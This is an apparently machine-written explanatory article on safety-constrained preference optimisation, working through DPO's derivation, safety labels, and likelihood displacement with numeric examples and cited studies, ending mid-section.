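# Safety-constrained preference optimisation: training language models on pairs of safer and less safe responses

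## Background: preference pairs, the reference model and safety labels

Safety-constrained preference optimisation is a group of methods for making a language model less likely to produce harmful text. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions and collect pairs of responses to the same prompt. People, or another model, judge which response is better and whether each one is safe. Training then makes the safer response more probable relative to the other. Many of these methods build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a general way to fit models to human preferences. The safety-constrained versions came later and needed safety labels, which the original method did not use.

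### The probability of a whole response

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To get the probability of a whole response, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

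Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model, which researchers call a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09. Real responses are much longer, and 200 tokens at 0.8 each give a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰. Such a number means little by itself, so researchers compare the probabilities of two responses, or of the same response under two models. They use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so training can make one response more likely only by making others less likely.

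### From demonstrations to comparisons

A model pretrained on a large body of text is good at continuing text but not at doing what a user asks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers teach it to follow instructions by collecting prompts with good responses and training the model to give those responses a higher probability, token by token. Alpaca-7B, for example, is Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions with responses.

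A model trained to follow instructions can also follow harmful ones. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) started from Alpaca-7B partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers. Their annotators judged 53.08% of its responses harmful on evaluation prompts weighted towards dangerous topics.

Demonstrations give a model examples of what to write, but none of what to avoid. Rafailov and colleagues use the example of a coding assistant, which should know common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should not make them in its own code. A comparison includes an example of what to avoid, because one of its two responses is marked as worse. Comparisons are also often easier to collect, since picking the better of two answers takes less skill than writing an expert one.

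Each data point is a preference triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, which consists of a prompt $x$ and a pair of responses, the preferred $y_w$ (the "winner") and the dispreferred $y_l$ (the "loser"). In the standard recipe, the SFT model writes both responses and a person picks one, so the comparison is between texts that the model actually produces.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning choices into something a computer can optimise takes a theory of how the choices arise. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking by paired comparison. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

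$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95% of the time. The model therefore allows for annotators who disagree or make mistakes.

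The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. This is convenient for the mathematics of DPO but awkward for safety, because a reward fitted to comparisons alone has no natural zero, and so no particular value marks the line between safe and unsafe. For the same reason, when reporting results in *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had to set their helpfulness scale by hand, with the SFT model at 0 and a model trained purely for helpfulness at 10.

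### The reference policy and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts in three phases. Developers first produce an SFT model. They then sample pairs of responses from it, record which response people choose in each pair, and fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it to maximise the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the recorded choices. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores.

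The last phase needs a brake. The reward model is only an estimate, and it is accurate only on text resembling the text it was fitted to. Developers therefore keep a frozen model, usually the SFT model, as a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

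The first term is the average reward of the responses that the trained model $\pi_\theta$ writes. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Its building block is the log-ratio of a response:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A log-ratio of zero means that training has not changed the response's probability. Doubling the probability gives a log-ratio of about 0.69, and halving it gives about −0.69. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the trained model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalised for diverging from the reference, so a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer. The penalty protects against errors in the reward model. It also keeps the model's answers varied; without it, training might collapse onto a single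 high-scoring reply.

The penalty applies to any departure from the reference model, including a departure from its harmful behaviour, so it does not in itself make the trained model safer. With Alpaca-7B as the reference, the penalty favours staying close to a model that often complied with dangerous requests. The reference can also change between rounds of training. Dai and colleagues trained in three rounds with $\beta$ at 0.1, and each new round used the previous round's finished model as its reference.

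RLHF requires developers to train a separate reward model and keep sampling from the language model throughout the last phase. Rafailov and colleagues removed both requirements by showing that the policy that maximises the penalised objective determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, DPO, therefore uses $\beta$ times the log-ratio in place of a learned reward and trains the language model directly on preference triples. It still relies on the reference policy and the Bradley–Terry assumption.

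### Two kinds of safety label

A preference triple records which response is better, but not whether it is clearer, more accurate or less dangerous. For safety work, annotators make two further kinds of judgement, and confusing the two leads to mistakes about what a trained model has learned.

A safer-than label records which of two responses is safer, while a safety label records whether a single response is safe. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected both kinds of label for a large set of questions and answers. Annotators first read each answer together with its question, checked the answer against 14 categories of harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Because they judged question and answer together, a polite refusal of an alarming request counts as safe. They then ranked the answers to each question, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

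The two labels are only partly connected. Ji and colleagues required a safe response to rank above an unsafe one for harmlessness, so the safety labels determine which response is labelled safer when they differ, but not when they match. Knowing only that one response is safer than another doesn't establish whether either is safe. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a later dataset from the same group, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) told annotators to pick the safer response even when both were harmful to the same degree of severity, unless the two were almost identical. The response labelled safer can therefore still be plainly harmful.

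Methods that use both preferences and safety labels extend the triple to five entries, $(x, y_w, y_l, h_w, h_l)$. In Kim and colleagues' version, $y_w is the more helpful response, and each $h$ is 1 if the response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. *BSO* (2026) uses the same layout. Notation varies between papers, however, and in the harmlessness data of Dai and colleagues, $y_w$ is the *more harmful* response.

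Dai and colleagues chose that order because they were fitting a cost, a number for how harmful a response is, with values above zero meaning unsafe. Comparisons alone could not determine where zero should be, so they imagined a response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, set its cost to zero, and treated every safety label as a comparison with it. A label of "unsafe" means that a response has a higher cost than the imagined one, and a label of "safe" means that it has a lower cost.

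### Three kinds of pair

Two responses to the same prompt can both be safe, both be unsafe, or include one of each. A model could produce any of these pairs for the invented prompt "How can I read my sister's diary without her noticing?"

| Kind of pair | One response | The other response | Do the safety labels settle which is safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Suggests asking her what has been worrying her (safe) | Explains how to open the lock and put the diary back as it was (unsafe) | Yes, the first |
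| Both-safe | Suggests asking her what has been worrying her (safe) | Declines in one sentence (safe) | No |
| Both-unsafe | Explains how to open the lock and put the diary back as it was (unsafe) | Says to take it while she is out (unsafe) | No |

In the both-safe pair, a helpfulness preference rightly favours the suggestion to talk, which is more useful to the reader than a bare refusal. In the both-unsafe pair, an annotator would probably call the second response safer because it offers less to act on, although it still encourages the snooping.

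### How a preference for helpfulness can reward harm

Annotators in these projects judge helpfulness by how well a response deals with the request, without considering harm. For dangerous requests, judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness therefore tend to conflict. Ji and colleagues use the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. A thorough, accurate answer counts as helpful and as extremely harmful. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines include a similar example about building a bomb, where a more accurate and detailed answer is less safe. A method that trains on helpfulness preferences will make the detailed answer more probable, because nothing in its data marks that answer as bad.

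Helpfulness and safety labels often conflict, but not always. PKU-SafeRLHF includes a prompt about bribing an official without leaving evidence. One response describes how to pay through an intermediary, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. Annotators rated the second response both more helpful and safer. For a prompt about breaking into a government database, both responses were unsafe, and annotators rated the more helpful one as less safe.

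Kim and colleagues measured how the choice of preference affects a trained model. They ran ordinary DPO twice from the same SFT model and on the same dataset of about 27,000 pairs, once with helpfulness preferences and once with harmlessness preferences. They then tested both models on the 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest, a public test set, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The harmless ratio, the share of responses judged safe, was 14.5% for the model trained on helpfulness and 81.5% for the model trained on harmlessness. The training method was the same, so the gap comes from what the annotators had been asked to compare. Kim and colleagues do not give an XSTest score for the original SFT model, so it is unclear how much of the helpfulness model's harmful behaviour was already present before DPO.

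Dai and colleagues also asked annotators for a single overall verdict, weighing usefulness against harm, on the responses from their first round. Annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on the overall verdict, compared with 69.00% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone. RLHF on the overall verdicts made the model notably more helpful, but it improved harmlessness much less than training on the separate judgements did.

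## How the loss favours the safer response

DPO adjusts a model's probabilities by minimising a loss computed from labels of which response is safer. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the penalised objective of RLHF, and the derivation is the same whatever quality the annotators compared. Here the annotators compared safety, so $y_w$ is the safer response and $y_l$ the less safe one.

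### From the penalised objective to a reward

The reward term and the KL penalty are both averages over the model's own responses, so for a single prompt they fit in one bracket:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. The reward can then move inside the logarithm as a factor $\exp(r/\beta)$:

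$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)} \right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. It consists of the reference probabilities, each scaled up or down according to its reward, but the scaled values do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, gives a proper distribution:

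$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy.

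The best policy therefore reweights the reference model's probabilities by reward. Suppose one response has a reward 0.2 higher than another. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the first against the second grow by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. With $\beta = 0.5$, they grow by a factor of only about 1.5.

Developers cannot apply this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues instead took the logarithm of both sides and solved for the reward:

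$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any policy is optimal for some reward. That reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a term that nobody can compute but that is the same for every response to the prompt.

### The loss for a pair

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction in the Bradley–Terry formula removes it. What remains, apart from the factor $\beta$, is the difference between the two log-ratios, or the gap. With $\ell_\theta(y)$ standing for the log-ratio of a response $y$, the gap is

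$$g = \ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)$$

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(\beta g)$. DPO trains the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\beta g)\big]$$

At the start of training, the model is usually a copy of the reference policy. Both log-ratios are then zero, so the predicted probability that the safer response is preferred is 50% for every pair, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

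The gap can also be written as a change in odds:

$$g = \log O_\theta - \log O_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $O_\theta$ is the safer response's probability divided by the less safe one's under the trained model, and $O_{\text{ref}}$ is the same ratio under the reference policy. The second term is fixed, so the loss depends only on how probable the safer response is relative to the less safe one. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.02 and 0.01, even though the second model rarely produces the safer response.

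Rafailov and colleagues proved that dropping the prompt-only term does not reduce expressive power. For any preferences the Bradley–Terry model can describe, there is a policy whose log-ratios also describe them, provided the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. This result is about fitting comparisons, and a positive log-ratio is not evidence that a response is safe.

### What one pair does to the model

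Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one pair, that direction is

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\, \underbrace{\sigma(-\beta g)}_{\text{weight}}\, \Big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta(y_l)\Big]$$

The reference policy does not change, so a response's log-ratio rises exactly when its probability does. Inside the bracket, the first term raises the probability of the safer response and the second lowers that of the less safe one. Both are weighted by the probability, under the model's implied rewards, that the less safe response is preferred. This weight starts at 0.5, rises if the less safe response comes to have the higher implied reward, and shrinks towards zero as the safer response's lead grows.

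The weight matters in practice. As a baseline, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to raise the log-probability of the preferred response and lower that of the other, with no weight that fades. On a summarisation task, the model produced little more than the word "when" repeated. Without a fading weight, training can keep lowering the less preferred response's log-probability long after the model has learned the comparison, because a log-probability has no lower limit.

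Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, worked out the same update in terms of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. A change in that sum shifts both responses' log-probabilities equally, so it cancels in the bracket. The update therefore pushes the safer response's logit up and the less safe response's logit down equally, and it contains no term for any third response.

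### What β controls

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy, and it also determines how large the gap $g$ in the loss must be to match the annotators' choices. Suppose that annotators prefer a refusal to a harmful answer nine times in ten. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta g) = 0.9$, where the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer have grown by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 81, and for $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 3.5 billion. Because these odds compare whole responses, even the second factor requires the probability of each token to change by only 5 or 6% if the change is spread evenly over two responses of 200 tokens each.

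Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. A value of 0.1 is also common in safety work. *HARC* (2026) trained a comparison model using DPO with this value on 3,000 mixed pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, always with the safe response as the preferred one. Training took one pass through the data, or about 188 updates.

When a dataset holds one label per pair and the labels never conflict, as in that run, widening the gap always reduces the loss a little further, so no finite gap minimises it. The reference policy then restrains the model only through the shrinking weight, and how far the model moves also depends on the learning rate and on when the developers stop training.

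### An example with three possible responses

Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request in only three ways. Under the reference policy, it refuses with probability 0.20, gives a vague harmful answer with probability 0.50 and gives a detailed harmful answer with probability 0.30. The training data contain one mixed pair for this request, with the refusal as the preferred response and the detailed answer as the rejected one.

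The update raises the logit of the refusal and lowers that of the detailed answer by the same amount. Suppose that training continues until each has moved by 1. The refusal's share is then multiplied by $e$, the detailed answer's share is divided by $e$, and the vague answer's share stays as it was:

$$0.20 \times e = 0.544, \qquad 0.50 \times 1 = 0.500, \qquad 0.30 \times e^{-1} = 0.110$$

These add up to 1.154, and dividing by that total gives probabilities of about 0.47 for the refusal, 0.43 for the vague answer and 0.10 for the detailed answer. The refusal's probability has more than doubled, and the detailed answer's has fallen by two thirds. The vague answer, which was not in the pair, has lost about a seventh of its probability, only because the refusal now takes up more of the total. The chance of a harmful answer of either kind has fallen from 80% to 53%.

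The gap is now 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is $\sigma(-0.2)$, or about 0.45, down only slightly from 0.50. The model's implied rewards still correspond to only a 55% chance that an annotator would pick the refusal, although the odds of the refusal against the detailed answer have risen from 2 to 3 to about 5 to 1. Training would therefore continue at almost its initial strength. If each logit moved by 3 instead of 1, the probabilities would be about 0.89 for the refusal, 0.11 for the vague answer and 0.003 for the detailed answer, so in this simple model the refusal eventually displaces the vague answer as well.

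A real network does not store a separate logit for each response. All responses share the same parameters, and an update made for one pair also changes responses outside it. The loss doesn't distinguish between these outcomes as long as the gap is the same:

| Situation | Refusal | Vague harmful answer | Detailed harmful answer | Gap | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.69 |
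| Refusal's logit up by 1, detailed answer's down by 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Only the detailed answer's logit falls, by 2 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.60 |
| The vague answer's logit rises as a side effect | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.60 |

In the third row, most of the probability taken from the detailed answer has gone to the vague one. In the last row, the refusal has become *less* likely than before training, an effect called likelihood displacement. Zhao and colleagues point out that such side effects could arise if the changes that separate the two responses in a pair also make some unseen response more likely, because DPO has no term to prevent this.

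The gap can also widen without changing the model's behaviour. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report three attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model safer with DPO, none of which stopped it from complying with harmful requests. In one of them, the reward margin, which is $\beta$ times the gap, reached what they call a perfect value of 1.0, but the text the model wrote freely did not change at all. This can happen because training measures the gap on the fixed responses in the data. If the model would hardly ever write either response, the odds between them can shift enormously without a user noticing any effect.

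### What the rejected response adds

One alternative is to drop the less safe response and use supervised training on the safer one. The loss is then $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which depends on the absolute probability of the safer response and keeps falling until that probability reaches 1.

In the three-response example, supervised training raises the refusal's logit in proportion to one minus its probability and lowers every other logit in proportion to that response's own probability. A single step of size 1 changes the logits by +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3, and the resulting probabilities are about 0.46 for the refusal, 0.31 for the vague answer and 0.23 for the detailed one. The refusal ends up almost exactly where DPO put it:

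| Training | Refusal | Vague harmful answer | Detailed harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the refusal alone | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| DPO, refusal over detailed answer | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

Supervised training most strongly lowers the probability of the likeliest alternative, here the vague answer, because nothing in its data marks the detailed answer as worse. DPO takes probability mainly from the response that annotators rejected, here the detailed answer. If the detailed answer is much more dangerous than the vague one, the DPO model is safer, even though both models give a harmful answer slightly more than half the time. If the two answers are equally dangerous, training on the rejected response has almost no benefit in this example.

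Supervised training also lowers the probability of other good responses that are missing from the data, such as a safe and useful suggestion. In the simplified model, DPO does not change the logits of these responses.

Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO's loss is badly suited to teaching refusals because its push on the safe response fades once that response has pulled ahead of the harmful one, even if it is still unlikely. A supervised term would keep raising the safe response's absolute probability. They are right that the push fades, but how soon depends on $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight on the push falls to a tenth only when the gap between the two responses reaches about 22. Their proposed method trains on the safe response with a supervised term and lowers the probability of the harmful one with a separate term.

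### Supervised training, DPO and both together

Developers can often use both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When no suitable SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred responses, then using the result as the reference policy for DPO. In their summarisation experiments, supervised training on the preferred summaries barely improved on the SFT model, while DPO's summaries beat the human-written references in about 61% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. That experiment measured quality, and the results for safety are less uniform.

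Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLM Like Software*, compared supervised training, DPO and a combination of the two. They froze the original model and trained a "patch" to make it behave like a safer model. The patch is a set of 50 learnable vectors placed before the prompt. In the supervised stage, they trained the patch to reproduce the safer model's responses. In the DPO stage, they used the safer model's response as the preferred one and the original model's as the rejected one. They report that supervised training alone kept the text fluent but brought only limited gains in safety, while DPO alone made the output safer but damaged the quality of the text. Combining them made the responses safer and kept them reasonably fluent.

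The figures for the combination come from prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 responses was toxic. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Model | Toxic rate, original | Toxic rate, patched | Toxic rate, safer model | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, patched |
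|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 12.5% | 46.7% | 8.67 | 10.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 45.8% | 35.8% | 8.04 | 14.40 |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 9.09 | 12.55 |

For two of the three models, the patch had a lower toxic rate than the safer model it was meant to imitate. Imitation alone would probably produce a rate close to the safer model's. The rejected responses may explain the difference, since they let training move the model away from less safe responses as well as toward safer ones. The patch still made all three models somewhat less fluent, especially Llama-3-8B.

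Arif and colleagues also varied $\beta$. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 halved the toxicity score, from about 0.24 to 0.12, and raised perplexity from about 10.8 to 13.2. At 0.7, the model was little safer and less fluent still. This conflicts with the usual interpretation of $\beta$, because toxicity should have gone up if a larger value simply kept the model closer to where it started. One likely reason is that they used the safer model as the reference policy, not the one they were training, so the gap need not start at zero. Where the patched model still favours the toxic response more than the reference does, the gap is negative, and a larger $\beta$ increases the weight on that pair. A larger $\beta$ also scales up the gradient directly, although many optimisers rescale their steps and cancel part of this effect.

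Other comparisons favour supervised training. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, found that supervised training outperformed DPO on OPT-350M when a reward model scored the responses for harmlessness and helpfulness. After three failed attempts with DPO, Menezes and colleagues used supervised training on safe responses. The final model's safety rate on a test of 218 prompts had a confidence interval with a lower bound of 94.1%. Both results come from models with fewer than two billion parameters, so they may not carry over to larger ones.

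Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, applied DPO after supervised training to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF translated into Hausa. Every version of the model, including the untuned one, refused all 500 harmful test prompts, so the experiment could not show a gain in safety. With 3,000 human-corrected pairs, the rate of mistaken refusals of harmless prompts was 40.5% after supervised training and 11.0% after DPO, compared with 9.6% for the untuned model. The quality of the Hausa in the model's refusals, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.238 after supervised training to 0.023 after DPO, compared with 0.021 for the untuned model. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute this fall to the relative loss, which gives the model no incentive to write the preferred response well, and conclude that supervised training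 teaches a model how to refuse while DPO teaches it when. Because both measures returned almost to their untuned levels, the results could also mean that DPO undid most of what supervised training had taught.

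## When the safer response loses probability too

DPO can widen the gap between a safer and a less safe response while making both of them less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Other groups had already noticed this drop, but it was unclear where the lost probability went.

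Any probability the preferred response loses must go to other responses. Suppose a model is trained to prefer "I can't help with that" to "I won't help with that". The displacement is benign if the lost probability moves to "Sorry, I can't do that", which is as good as the preferred response, but catastrophic if it moves to a response that carries out a harmful request.

### A minimal loss with most of the probability elsewhere

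In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) constructed a small example of how far the safer response's probability can fall. A model has three possible responses, and the training data contain one comparison between two of them.

| Policy | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Response absent from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
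| One policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Policy found by PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ is the probability of the preferred response and $b$ that of the dispreferred one, the DPO loss in this example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not, so it is the same whether the model gives the preferred response every time or only one time in ten. PPO cannot move any probability to the absent response, because its best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor, and the absent response's reference probability is zero. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that every policy PPO can find from a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

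A real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability. The example also shows only that the loss permits such an outcome, not that training leads to it. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained small neural networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses, where the data compared only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some uncovered responses too highly, but PPO still kept their probabilities low. PPO applies its KL penalty to responses that the model generates during training, whereas DPO calculates log-ratios only for the responses in its dataset.

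### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could devise. Each prompt asked whether the model would say something like a given statement, and the model answered with a single token. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO for 100 steps on one prompt, with one answer preferred to another and $\beta$ at 0.1. They did this for ten prompts per pair of answers and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

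| Model | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | Largest fall in the preferred answer's probability | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", variants of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
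| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

The variants differ only in capital letters or a leading space, which make them separate tokens for the model. The displacement was benign when the two answers had opposite meanings, but when their meanings were similar, some of the probability went to answers that meant something else.

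The falls in the table may not reflect a loss over the whole run, because each is the largest drop between any two steps and can start from a peak that training produced. In four of the six rows, the preferred answer was still among the three biggest gainers in probability after all 100 steps. Gemma-2B's "No", for example, finished with a probability 0.84 higher than at the start. By the start-to-finish definition, those four rows are not cases of displacement.

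The rise of "Yes" was also brief. In OLMo-1B, it gained 0.40 on average within the first five steps, in all eight of the runs that counted. By step 25, it was no longer among the top three gainers, and "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. Whether such a brief reversal matters depends on when training stops. Safety training often makes only one pass through the data, so it could end while the wrong answer is still rising.

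### Why similar responses cause displacement

Razin and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a model calculates its logits. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its unembedding $W_z$. The token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_z, h \rangle$, the sum of the products of their matching entries.

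For a pair of one-token responses, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Any other token gains or loses according to how well its own unembedding lines up with that direction:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \;\propto\; \langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle + c$$

Here $t$ is training time and $c$ is the same for every such token.

An invented example shows how "Yes" can gain probability. Suppose each unembedding is a single number for how strongly the token denies something: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". The hidden embedding starts at zero, so each token has a probability of one third. Training to favour "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. If it moves one unit that way, the logits change by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", and the new probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The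 loss has fallen because "No" is now 2.7 times as probable as "Never", but "Yes" has most of the probability. This happens because the subtraction cancels the denial that "No" and "Never" share, leaving a direction that lowers both of their logits.

The cancellation can be almost as complete in real unembeddings, which have thousands of entries. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" had a component of only 0.16 along the unembedding of "No" and 3.14 perpendicular to it.

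Training also changes the unembeddings, which helps the preferred token. Razin and colleagues proved that if the hidden embedding stays fixed, training on a single pair of one-token responses never lowers the preferred one's probability. The same is true of the three-response example in the previous section when the refusal's logit rises and the detailed answer's logit falls by equal amounts. Displacement therefore requires hidden embeddings that change during training, as they do in ordinary fine-tuning.

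That proof counts against a rival explanation from Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland, who attributed displacement to a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of the dispreferred response mostly raises the probability of tokens that are already likely. The effect exists, but in the fixed-embedding setting that they analysed, the upward push on the preferred response outweighs it. Other researchers had attributed displacement to small models, large datasets or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues saw preferred responses lose probability in a model with eight billion parameters, with a single training prompt, and in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning, so none of these factors is necessary, although additional training examples can make displacement worse.

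### A score for finding the risky pairs

Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every position. Razin and colleagues add these up for each response and compare the totals in a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\, y_{w,<k}}$$

The term $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the corresponding sum for the dispreferred response. The first part of the score measures how similar the two responses' hidden embeddings are, and the second subtracts the preferred response's similarity to itself. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The full derivation weights each pair of positions by its own coefficient. On average, more than 69% of these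 coefficients were positive, and the score sets them all to one for simplicity.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general preferences, and took 512 pairs at each of five points in the ranking. They ran DPO on each group separately. Groups with higher scores showed more displacement, without exception, and in the low-scoring groups the preferred responses became more probable. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Two responses can therefore share few words and still be similar in the way that predicts displacement.

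The score tends to be higher when the dispreferred response is longer, because almost all the inner products are positive and a longer response adds more of them. A length-normalised version replaces each sum with an average, so the score is zero when the two responses have the same average embedding. Neither version predicts which responses will gain the lost probability, so a high score cannot be used to tell benign displacement from catastrophic displacement.

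### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues next trained two models to refuse unsafe requests. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of them, and built a separate dataset for each model in four steps:

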